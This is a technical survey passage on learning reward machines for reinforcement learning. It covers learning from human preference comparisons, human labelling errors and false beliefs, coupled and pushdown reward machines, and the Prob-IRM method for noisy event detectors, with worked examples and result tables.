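The learner has to choose a question before seeing the answer, so it uses two rules to estimate each question's loss. One assumes the worst answer other than "incomparable", and the other averages the losses from earlier questions of the same type. The EXP4 algorithm gradually shifts weight to whichever rule has worked better. The learner then picks a question at random, favoring the one with the lower estimated loss. Shah and colleagues prove that, if the answers are correct, the learner identifies the correct machine after finitely many questions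 with probability 1.

The loss formula has a weakness at high label costs. In the example, a comparison that eliminates nothing has a loss of 0.25, which is lower than the loss of the useful label.

### The robot task and larger machines

In the main experiment, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and if it gets wet it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The robot already knows the first two requirements, and the learner must discover the drying rule. The simulated teacher uses a random ranking that respects membership and leaves about a tenth of pairs incomparable.

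Shah and colleagues fixed the cost of a comparison at 1 and raised the cost of a label from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. With each doubling, the learner asked for fewer labels and requested an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it avoided. If a comparison takes a person five seconds, this trade saves time only when a label takes more than about ten seconds. The researchers did not measure how long people need for either.

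The baseline, a standard implementation of L*, needed 11 labels and 2 equivalence queries, not counting questions that the robot's existing knowledge could answer. When each label carried a penalty of 4, the mixed learner needed fewer labels but more questions overall. Comparisons did not reduce the number of equivalence queries, which are the hardest questions for a person to answer.

The rate of about two comparisons per label does not carry over to other machines. Shah and colleagues also tested the Tomita languages, seven small benchmark problems for DFA learning. Compared with a learner that used no comparisons, the mixed learner at a label cost of 8 made about 1.3 comparisons per label saved on one language and about 12 on another. They then enlarged one of the languages, which forbids more than a set number of zeros in a row. The averages over ten trials were:

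| States | Labels (cost 1) | Comparisons (cost 1) | Labels (cost 8) | Comparisons (cost 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 |

For the six-state machine, raising the label cost from 1 to 8 reduced the number of labels by about 9 but added 184 comparisons, or about 21 for each label saved. That is a poor trade when a label counts as only eight comparisons. By the learner's own measure, the total cost was 8 × 23.6 + 218.6, or about 407. It would have been about 294 if the learner had kept the mix of questions it chose at cost 1. The same is true of the other three rows. The weakness in the loss formula is one likely reason.

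A second scaling test went up to 40 states and needed only 11.3 labels and 31.4 comparisons at a label cost of 8. But these machines only counted the length of a sequence over a single symbol. The learner also used an average of 22.6 equivalence queries, and Shah and colleagues note that the counterexamples were highly informative. Neither test increased the number of propositions.

### Contradictions, and mistakes that cause none

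Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026), which includes the latest version of this work, describes two kinds of contradiction. The first is an impossible ranking, such as a cycle in which the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner can find it by drawing each preference as an arrow and checking whether any path leads back to its start. In the second, the teacher prefers a sequence labeled unacceptable to one labeled acceptable.

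When no reward machine fits the answers, the SAT solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that cannot all be true. The learner drops the answers that produced these conditions, or a person corrects them. The core shows which answers conflict but not which one is wrong, so dropping them all can discard correct answers.

Shah tested the learner on one Tomita language with 5%, 10% and 20% of answers flipped. It needed more questions as the error rate rose, because it had to discard and replace more answers.

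Many mistakes never cause a contradiction. For example, suppose a teacher compares three attempts at the coffee task. The first delivers coffee correctly, the second fails because it visits the office before the coffee machine, and the third breaks a decoration. The correct ranking, from best to worst, is first, second, third. The table shows two ways to get a single comparison wrong.

| Comparison | Correct answer | Mistake that causes a cycle | Mistake that goes unnoticed |
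|---|---|---|---|
| First or second? | first | first | **second** |
| Second or third? | second | second | second |
| First or third? | first | **third** | first |
| Resulting ranking | first, second, third | none | second, first, third |

In the last column, the teacher may have overlooked the order of the two visits, but the three answers still form a consistent ranking. If the teacher also labels the first attempt acceptable, the learner must treat the second as acceptable too, and it will consider only machines that reward going to the office before fetching coffee. The mistake becomes apparent only if the teacher later labels the second attempt or objects to a proposed machine.

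People are most likely to confuse neighbours in a ranking, and swapping two neighbours always produces another valid ranking, so checks for cycles will tend to miss the most common mistakes. Shah suggests a final round of redundant test questions, which can catch such errors if the person answers correctly the second time.

A wrong answer can also go undetected because adding states can make it fit. The solver may fail because the machine it is trying has too few states, and with enough states some machine will fit any set of answers that do not directly contradict each other. The wrong answer may then appear as an extra state or transition that looks like part of the task.

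### Do people compare total reward or quality of decisions?

Programs answered every question in these experiments, as they did for REMAP and Quintic. The evidence about human answers comes from studies in which people compared trajectories for purposes other than teaching an automaton.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the usual assumption that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best possible decisions. If nothing in the environment is random, the regret of a clip is

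V(start) − (total reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a state. Suppose each step costs 1 and a van starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a total of −2 and leave V(end) at −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away also give −2, but V(end) is now −7 and the regret is 4. The totals are equal, but regret favours the first clip, as most people presumably would.

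The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the rewards in a 10 by 10 delivery grid. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model's predictions by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's answer, so lower scores are better. Guessing scored 0.69, the total-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave. The regret model fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

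A preference based on regret can break the membership-respecting rule. Suppose one clip shows an agent carrying the coffee along the shortest route but ends just before the agent reaches the office. Another shows a delivery after a long detour. If time matters, the unfinished attempt has less regret, and a person might prefer it. A learner that treats this preference as a hard constraint and knows that the delivery was acceptable will infer that the unfinished attempt was acceptable too. Showing complete attempts from the same starting point would help. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models then make the same predictions if there is no randomness.

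Training and instructions can also change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed 39 people each clip's total reward, 43 people its regret, and 42 people neither. Both displays moved answers significantly towards the displayed quantity (p < 0.01). The displays required knowing the correct rewards, so in a second experiment the researchers trained people to judge by one quantity or the other, with ten people per group and 50 comparisons each. The training also shifted answers as intended (p < 0.01). But when people trained on one grid and then judged trajectories on another, only the training in total reward had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that the regret training was too tiring.

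Changing the question's wording had significant effects only in some settings. A designer could train people to follow the membership-respecting rule in the same way, but these experiments did not include that training.

### False beliefs about the environment

A person may want the right outcome but misunderstand how the environment works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates. Participants helped plan a route for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie on a grid full of holes. The goal was the same for everyone, but half the participants read that the ground was stable, and the others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes.

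Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles to stop a plan partway. They never saw Elfie walk, so they could not learn from watching how likely a slip was. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

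The instructions changed people's beliefs, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. The effect of the instructions on feedback through stated beliefs was 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65), averaged over grassy and icy scenery. The total effect, including the part that did not run through stated beliefs, was about one standard deviation. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so there is no sign that comparisons protect against false beliefs.

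The instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings, and watching the agent move might correct some of those misunderstandings. But the result is a problem for a learner that looks for contradictions, because someone who wrongly believes that the edges are slippery will prefer the longer route every time. Their answers contain no cycles, and if "next to a hole" is one of the propositions, the learner can build a machine that forbids it, which would encode a false belief about the ground as a rule of the task.

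### Human and simulated teachers compared

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and simulated teachers directly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run, using a neural reward model and 1,000 comparisons per task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the answer. The simulated teacher always chose the clip with the higher total reward under a hand-written reward function.

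The table shows performance relative to an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward, where 1 means equally good.

| Stage | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last round of feedback | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After it | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's answers and the program's led to similar results until the last round, when the program's produced better agents. After the first round, when both had judged the same clips, people's answers had produced slightly better agents on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find clips harder to compare as behaviour gets closer to the target. The scoring somewhat favours the program, though, because it uses the same reward that generated the program's answers. People may simply have had a different idea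 of walking. The "walk" learned from their answers included moments with both feet off the ground.

An automaton learner could run into the same problem. As it eliminates candidates, the remaining machines may differ only on unusual sequences, and the comparisons that separate them may be hard to judge. It would also usually rely on one teacher's answers instead of the majority answer of fifty.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, also compared human and simulated teachers on which behaviours they preferred and how the resulting agents acted. Their between-subjects study had 18 users. If the users were split into two equal groups, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of around 1.4 standard deviations or more.

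Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a weak preference may reflect a difficult comparison rather than real indifference, and finds that response times and gaze carry information about the size of the gap between the options that the answers do not. But REMAP merges two unknowns after a tie, and the membership-respecting rule forces the two sequences to have the same label, so an interface should offer "can't tell" separately from "equal". Shah and colleagues' "incomparable" could serve as the "can't tell" option because it adds no constraint. When Metcalf and colleagues let people choose "cannot tell", it was the majority answer for up to 27 of the 200 pairs in a round.

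### Replacing hard constraints with probabilities

A learner could treat reward machines that conflict with an answer as less likely instead of eliminating them. Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance for careless answers when they trained neural reward models.

In the coffee task with the unnoticed mistake, suppose that two machines are equally likely at first. The ordered machine requires coffee before the office, and the unordered machine accepts either order. Assume that a person prefers an acceptable sequence to an unacceptable one 90% of the time, and picks at random when both are acceptable. The mistaken preference for "office, coffee" then has a probability of 0.1 under the ordered machine and 0.5 under the unordered one. This makes the ordered machine one-fifth as likely as the unordered one, but does not rule it out.

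Each correct answer about a similar pair has a probability of 0.9 under the ordered machine and 0.5 under the unordered one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the ordered machine by 1.8. After three correct answers, those odds are 0.2 × 1.8³, or about 1.17 to 1. A hard constraint would have excluded the ordered machine after the first answer, unless a later contradiction led the learner to drop that answer.

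This works when mistakes are occasional and independent. If the person makes the same mistake on three similar pairs, the odds against the ordered machine become 125 to 1. A false belief of the kind Shaheen and colleagues studied would therefore make the learner more confident in the wrong machine. To correct for it, the learner would have to estimate what the person believes as well as what they want. Shaheen and colleagues argue that reward learning needs to do this explicitly.

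The choice of likelihood also affects which rewards the comparisons can distinguish. With the total-reward model and clips of equal length, adding the same number to the reward for every step changes no prediction. A reward of −1 per step until the goal and a reward of +1 per step therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, as Knox and colleagues show, though the regret model distinguishes them. An agent trained on the +1 reward will avoid the goal so that it can keep collecting reward.

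Probabilities would also make the search harder. A SAT solver can stop at the first machine that meets every condition, but a probabilistic learner has to compare many machines that each fit some of the answers. It would need extra questions to outweigh mistakes, and it could no longer guarantee finding the correct machine after finitely many answers. Probabilities could also account for errors in the event detectors.

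## Coupled reward machines: sample efficiency and the growth in states

Researchers measure the sample efficiency of reward machines either in environment steps, which an agent takes to learn a good policy, or in human answers, which the learner needs to find the right reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues counted steps for machines they had written themselves, which required no human answers. Hsiung and colleagues counted comparisons, and REMAP takes no environment steps to produce a machine. A reduction in one unit does not imply a reduction in the other, and human answers are usually much scarcer. A simulator can run millions of steps overnight, while a person who takes five seconds per comparison makes 720 in an hour.

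### One step, one update per machine state

The saving in steps comes mainly from counterfactual experience. After each real step, the algorithm goes through every state the reward machine could have been in, works out the reward and next machine state for each, and trains the policy on all of these cases. This requires the machine's rules and an environment that behaves the same way in every machine state, as Office World does whether or not the agent has coffee.

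In the coffee task, suppose the agent has no coffee and steps from cell (4, 5) down into the office at (4, 4). The step earns 0 in the actual machine state, u₀, but would have earned 1 in u₁, the state with coffee. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation, can learn from both cases. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for "down" at (4, 5) with coffee rises to 0.5. The next time the agent walks from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the estimate for "down" at (4, 6) with coffee rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, where 0.9 is the discount on later rewards. By the time the agent finds the coffee machine, its estimates already favour moving towards the office.

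Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of cell and machine state. In 60 runs on the four Office World tasks, Q-learning with the updates learned optimal behaviour much sooner than Q-learning without them. The advantage was smaller when the agent had only the hardest task to learn, and larger in Craft World, where rewards are rarer.

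The updates help less when no machine state makes the reward easier to reach. In a second task for the simulated running robot, the machine was a chain of six states and gave a reward only at a distant point F. Imagining the robot in a later state of the chain did not bring it any closer to F, and the updates gave unreliable results. A hierarchical method did best. It learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and rewards each policy for reaching the next state, but it can learn solutions that are poor overall. In Office World, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

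Counterfactual updates also take more computing time, because each step triggers one update per machine state. Average running time rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds on the single Office World task, and from 1.3 to 49.2 minutes when the agent learned all ten Craft World tasks together. If the machine were learned from mistaken human answers, every step would also train the policy on the machine's errors, including those in states the agent had never reached.

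Theory gives some support for the saving in steps. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, bound an agent's regret, the total reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy. For attempts of H steps, O observations, A actions and T steps overall, the main term in their bound grows with √(HOAT), ignoring logarithms, and does not depend on the number of machine states, Q. An algorithm that treats each pair of observation and machine state as unrelated can guarantee no better than √(HQOAT), which is 32 times as large for a machine with 1,024 states.

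However, the bound takes this simple form only when T is at least H³O³A², which is about 20 trillion steps for a grid the size of Office World and attempts of 100 steps. The agent must also know the machine. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have to learn a machine's transition probabilities by acting, and its general bounds include the number of machine states.

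### When subtasks can come in any order

An ordinary reward machine doubles in size with each subtask that can be done in any order, reaching 1,024 states for ten. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, try to keep this growth from slowing the agent's learning. In their main example, Delivery, an agent on a 10 by 10 grid must bring every box to a station, carrying one box at a time. They define three kinds of machine:

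- A numeric reward machine replaces the individual boxes with a counter. Its transitions depend on whether the number of uncollected boxes has just fallen, has reached zero, or neither. Two working states, "find a box" and "go to the station", are enough for any number of boxes. This makes the machine easy to write, but an agent cannot learn from it directly, because "find a box" covers many different stages of the task. A program first has to expand it.
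- An agenda reward machine labels each state with its distance from the start, the set of subtasks that remain, and the current objective. States with the same label are merged. For example, carrying the last box to the station is one state, regardless of which box it is.
- A coupled reward machine splits each state in which the agent has a choice. With boxes 1 and 2 left, it has one state for "fetch box 1" and another for "fetch box 2", and the agent occupies both until it collects a box.

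The agenda machine still has a state for every set of remaining boxes. REMAP would also merge the duplicate states, because it returns the smallest correct machine. The coupled machine has even more states than the agenda machine, but each corresponds to a single subtask, so many states can share a policy.

The algorithm QCoRM uses this to split learning into two levels. At the lower level, it learns one policy for each subtask, such as reaching box 1 or reaching the station, and updates the policies for all available subtasks after every step. At the upper level, it stores one estimate for each coupled state of how many steps remain in the task. In the paper's two-box example, these estimates are 12 steps if the agent fetches box 1 first and 10 if it starts with box 2, so it starts with box 2. The algorithm sometimes tries other choices and updates the estimates after each attempt.

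Counting the labels for Delivery shows which parts still grow exponentially:

| Boxes | Sets of remaining boxes | Coupled states | Low-level policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 111 | 6 |
| 8 | 256 | 1,279 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6,143 | 11 |

With eight boxes, an agenda machine has 510 working states. Ordinary Q-learning would need 204,000 values, one for each combination of working state, cell (100) and move (four). QCoRM needs 3,600 values for its nine policies, plus 1,279 step estimates. The number of states still grows exponentially, but this affects only a table with one number per state.

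Learning each subtask separately could lead to the same short-sighted behaviour as the hierarchical method, so QCoRM waits until the end of an attempt before rewarding its subtasks. If there are no intermediate rewards and the full reward is 1, a subtask earns 1 when it fits the best route found so far and γ^(δ+1) otherwise. γ is the discount factor, and δ is the larger of two numbers: how many more steps the attempt took than the best route, and how many steps earlier the subtask finished than it does on that route. With γ = 0.9, each subtask in an attempt three steps longer than the best route would earn at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Levina and colleagues prove that QCoRM keeps Q-learning's guarantee of an optimal solution when the values fit in a table.

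### Results in four domains

Levina and colleagues compared QCoRM with plain Q-learning on the machine, counterfactual updates, the hierarchical method and DiRL, an earlier algorithm that learns from logical specifications. Each run was limited to a million steps and 40 hours, and they report medians over ten runs. In Water World, the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls of given colours.

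| Domain | Subtasks | QCoRM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 to 8 boxes | optimal with two and with eight boxes | hierarchical method fastest with two, failed with eight; counterfactual updates slower than QCoRM with eight |
| Office World | coffee to 2 to 6 offices | ahead of counterfactual updates | hierarchical method sub-optimal; DiRL failed with six |
| Water World | 2 to 5 balls | fastest | counterfactual updates second; hierarchical method sub-optimal |
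| Running robot | 3 or 4 positions | slower at first with three; succeeded with four | none succeeded with four |

Delivery also shows a limit of counterfactual updates. Once the agent collects box 1, its cell is empty, so the agent can't learn from later visits what would happen if the box were still there. The algorithm has to leave out machine states in which box 1 remains, so it has fewer states to learn from as the task goes on. This problem does not arise in Office World, where the offices stay in place.

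In Water World, QCoRM settled on worse solutions when it received a fixed reward for each subtask. The delayed reward therefore matters, at least when the best way to reach one ball depends on where the next one is.

These results are good evidence that QCoRM saves environment steps, but the largest task had only eight subtasks. Delivery is also a weak test of choosing an order. The agent returns to the station after every box, so on an open grid the length of the route depends only on which box it fetches first. Eight boxes can be collected in 40,320 orders, but these have at most eight different lengths. A low-level policy ignores the remaining subtasks, so it cannot choose one coffee machine when the mail still has to be collected and another when it doesn't. This limitation could matter more if the starting position varied, but the agent started from the same position in every attempt.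 As in the original experiments, the researchers supplied the reward machine and the event detectors made no mistakes.

### Is a compact machine easier to learn from comparisons?

Coupled reward machines do not reduce the number of comparisons REMAP needs. A coupled machine gives the same rewards as the ordinary machine for the same task, so the teacher's answers are the same, and REMAP's guarantees are stated in terms of the number of ordinary states. For ten unordered subtasks, even if the designer allows only eleven inputs (one for each subtask and one for "nothing happened"), REMAP needs at least 1,024 states × 11 inputs = 11,264 comparisons, which would take nearly 16 hours at five seconds each.

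A learner that searched directly for compact machines might need fewer answers. For example, "do all ten subtasks" can be written as ten two-state machines, one per subtask, that must all accept, for a total of 20 states.

In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) learn such combinations from sequences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In one example, two small DFAs replaced a single DFA with nine states. The search was slower than for a single DFA because the program must also divide the states among the parts. In a gridworld test, the program generated labelled examples to explain an expert's demonstrations. It needed about as many for the combination as for a single DFA, but the combination captured the task exactly, while the single DFA from earlier work allowed some wrong behaviour.

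Part of the extra search time is avoidable. Lauffer and colleagues' program stores its examples as a tree with a node for every distinct beginning of a sequence. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) merges equivalent nodes first and finds combinations much faster, but someone still has to provide the same examples.

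Research on systems with several components running in parallel provides better evidence that learning can take fewer questions. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) extends L* to learn each component separately, without knowing the components in advance. Across more than 630 systems, their program needed up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries than learning each system as one large machine.

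It is unclear how much of this would carry over to comparisons. If the reward comes only when all ten subtasks are done, a sequence that misses one subtask ties with a sequence that misses nine. Most comparisons would be ties, which don't show which component was responsible. A teacher who preferred sequences with more subtasks done would give more useful answers, but REMAP would have to treat each level of progress as a different reward.

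More expressive conditions can also make machines smaller. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) allows conditions such as "every yellow checkpoint visited", which replace a group of states with one transition. A separate memory holds the record of visited checkpoints. The program learns machines from an agent's experience, without preference comparisons, and succeeds on tasks where methods for ordinary machines fail, partly because of the size of the search. With eight propositions and one condition per transition, the learner has 192 possible rules to consider for an ordinary machine with five states and 1,152 for one with ten.

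But a machine that is easier to learn may be less useful to the agent. Levina and colleagues point out that this kind of machine has a single state for all the unordered subtasks, so it gives no guidance on which to do next. It may take fewer questions to learn but more environment steps to train the agent. A program could learn the compact machine and then expand it into a coupled one for training, but none of these experiments tested that.

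### Counting and retracing a path

Some tasks have no finite reward machine. In one test environment, an agent visits a cell marked A until the mark changes to B, then has to visit C as many times as it visited A. The mark changes with probability one half after each visit, so the count has no upper limit. But a finite machine that counts to ten would cover all but one in 1,024 attempts.

Retracing a path is harder to approximate. Suppose an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. There are up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible routes of ten moves, and a finite machine needs a different state for each. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a stack, a list that it can read and change only at the top. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way back, it checks that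 each move is the opposite of the top item, then removes that item.

The policy needs to see only the top item of the stack. With up to ten moves stored there are about 1.4 million possible stacks, but the top can only be one of four directions or empty. Agents that saw only the top item learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while agents that saw the full stack succeeded only in the smallest. In a delivery task, agents that practised with four deliveries also learned to make eight. On a continuous task with moving balls, agents with the pushdown machine got better results than a recurrent network without it.

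Varricchione and colleagues leave counterfactual updates for pushdown machines to future work. Their results with an earlier design, which encodes the path in numerical counters, suggest why these updates may be difficult. When an agent used that design with counterfactual updates, it never learned even the smallest maze, probably because each step triggered updates for a huge number of counter values.

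Learning these machines from comparisons would need a different algorithm from REMAP. In the maze task, every route in requires a different route back, so each route in gives a different row in the table and the number of states grows without limit. A time limit would make the number of states finite, but REMAP would still have to compare sequences for each of the million ten-move routes.

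## Prob-IRM: learning a machine when event detectors make mistakes

The learners described so far all received correct events. A detector that works from camera images will sometimes be wrong, and even a small error rate makes an error likely over a long attempt. If a detector gives a false alarm in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With eight such detectors, one for each Office World proposition, and independent errors, the chance is above 99.9%. As in the coffee task, one error can leave the machine in the wrong state until the attempt ends.

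Parać and colleagues' Prob-IRM learns a reward machine from unreliable detections and uses it to train an agent. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier version that stored its values in tables and worked only in gridworlds. The 2026 version trains neural networks and also handles continuous movement.

### How much to trust a detection

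When an event is rare, many of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee detector is right 99% of the time both on and off those cells. In 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, the agent is on a coffee cell 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of these. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. So when it fires, the agent is at a coffee machine 198 times out of 304, or about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives 48% for the office, which occupies one cell.

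Prob-IRM therefore doesn't commit to a single machine state. It keeps a machine-state belief, which is a probability for each state the machine may be in. After every step, it calculates the new probability b′ of each state u′ from the old probabilities b:

b′(u′) = Σᵤ b(u) × P(the events of this step take the machine from u to u′)

In the coffee trajectory, the agent starts at cell (4, 6) and no detector fires. The belief is 0.9998 for "no coffee yet" and 0.0002 for "has coffee", which allows for a missed detection. The agent then steps left to (3, 6) and the coffee detector fires. The probability of "no coffee yet" becomes 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513), or about 0.349. The probability of "has coffee" becomes 0.9998 × 0.6513 plus the 0.0002 from before, or about 0.651. Repeating the calculation for the remaining steps gives:

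| Cell | Detector that fires | No coffee yet | Has coffee | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | none | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| (3, 6) | coffee | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| (4, 6) | none | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| (4, 5) | none | 0.348 | 0.651 | 0.000 |
| (4, 4) | office | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.313 |

The agent has delivered the coffee and both detectors have worked correctly, but the belief assigns a probability of only 31% to "delivered". Prob-IRM rewards the agent for any increase in the probability of success and penalises it for any increase in the probability of failure, so the agent receives about 0.31 for this delivery instead of 1. A program that treated every detection as correct would give the full 1, but it would also reward deliveries that never happened.

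The formula treats every detection as new evidence, so if the agent stays on the coffee cell and the detector keeps firing, the probability of "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. This rise is unjustified if the same misleading object sets off the detector each time. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments, but a camera-based detector that misclassifies a lamp as a coffee machine will probably do so in every frame.

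### From uncertain histories to a machine

Prob-IRM is uncertain about the events of an attempt but certain about its outcome: success, failure or neither. It learns as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task many times. For each attempt, the program records the outcome and the probability of every event at every step.
2. The program turns each uncertain history into ten definite ones by drawing each event at random with its recorded probability. It then deletes steps without events and immediate repetitions.
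3. It merges identical histories into one example with a larger weight. It also gives more weight to examples of rare outcomes, because an untrained agent seldom succeeds.
4. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, searches for logical rules that explain the examples. The rules describe a reward machine, and ILASP picks the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's size plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong.
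5. The agent trains with this machine using Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its neural network receives the machine-state belief along with the usual observation.
6. The program compares the belief at the end of each attempt with the actual outcome. If the average mismatch is too large, ILASP searches again. When a new machine with a better score replaces the old one, the agent's training starts afresh.

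For example, suppose only the coffee detector is unreliable and 80% of its alarms are correct. Of ten histories drawn from a successful delivery, about eight will be "coffee, office" and two just "office". A machine that requires coffee first misclassifies those two. Accepting "office" alone would fit all ten but misclassify every unfinished attempt in which the agent entered the office without coffee. Those attempts normally weigh more than the two histories, so ILASP keeps the coffee requirement despite the penalty. A learner that had to fit every example would find no machine, because "office" appears both as a success and as an unfinished attempt.

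As the agent improves, it repeats the same few routes, and evidence about other routes becomes scarce. So Prob-IRM generates extra examples from its current machine and gives them a quarter of the normal weight. This made learning substantially faster on the hardest continuous task.

### Results with noisy detectors

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three Office World tasks with random maps and three Water World tasks with coloured balls. They varied the noise by setting a detector's confidence, the probability that an event has really happened when its detector fires, to 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, but where the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, the detectors for both were noisy.

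The experiments compare Prob-IRM with three baselines. The first gives agents a correct handwritten machine and the same kind of belief that Prob-IRM uses. The second, Recurrent PPO, has no reward machine, but its neural network has a memory and receives the event probabilities directly. The third, ISA, is an earlier method that learns a machine but treats every detection as correct.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | ISA |
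|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matched the handwritten machine | never succeeded consistently | worse with noise |
| Coffee and mail, then office | close to the handwritten machine | failed | worse with noise |
| A, B, C, D in order | solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | failed | failed with noise |
| Red, green, blue in order | close to the handwritten machine | much slower | worse with noise |
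| Red before green, blue at any time | matched the handwritten machine | slower, but solved it | worse with noise |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at all levels | no progress | failed even without noise |

On most tasks, then, having to learn the machine lengthened training but otherwise did little harm. Recurrent PPO's failures are weaker evidence, because it failed on the Office World tasks even with perfect detectors, so noise was not the cause, and a different memory network might do better. ISA failed on the last task because the training set-up added so many conflicting examples at once that its search timed out.

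The noise was also milder than "80% confidence" may suggest. If coffee occupies two of 108 cells, a detector whose alarms are right 80% of the time must be correct in about 99.5% of steps. The detector in the worked example, which is correct in 99% of steps and has a confidence of 65%, is noisier than any in the main experiments.

With detectors at 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to error-free records of success becoming exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. But if each real event has an 80% chance of appearing in a sampled history, the share of complete histories falls only from about 51% for three locations to 33% for five, which is too gradual to explain the sharp drop by itself. False alarms probably contribute, because a longer task takes more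 steps and any step can produce one.

Noise also increased the share of training time spent searching for a machine. For the four-location task, ILASP took an average of 0.2% of the training time with perfect detectors, 1.8% at 90% confidence and 27% at 80%. In the worst run it took 75%. For the coffee task it never took more than 0.01%.

Two further tests on the coffee task used different noise. In one, Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect all eight events from 1,000 random attempts. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Agents with the handwritten machine fell short of optimal performance, and those with Prob-IRM did slightly worse. Learning a better machine would have helped very little, because the detectors were already limiting the agents.

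In the other test, the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, and Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The program ends an attempt once it assigns a 50% probability to the attempt being over, and with the handwritten machine, false alarms could raise the probability to that level too early. The learned machine shifted probability towards "delivered" more slowly, which helps the agent but complicates the claim that reward machines are readable. Part of a learned machine's structure may compensate for bad detectors, and a person reading the diagram could mistake it for part of the task.

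### What Prob-IRM still assumes

Prob-IRM learns from the outcome of every attempt, not from preferences, and each outcome must be reported correctly. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could do this. In their experiments, each round of policy training used 32,768 steps, and an attempt at the coffee task lasted at most 500. A supervisor would therefore have to judge more than 65 attempts per round without making any of the mistakes discussed in the section on human teachers. The rewards are fixed in advance at 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, allow rewards to vary at random but assume that events are detected correctly.

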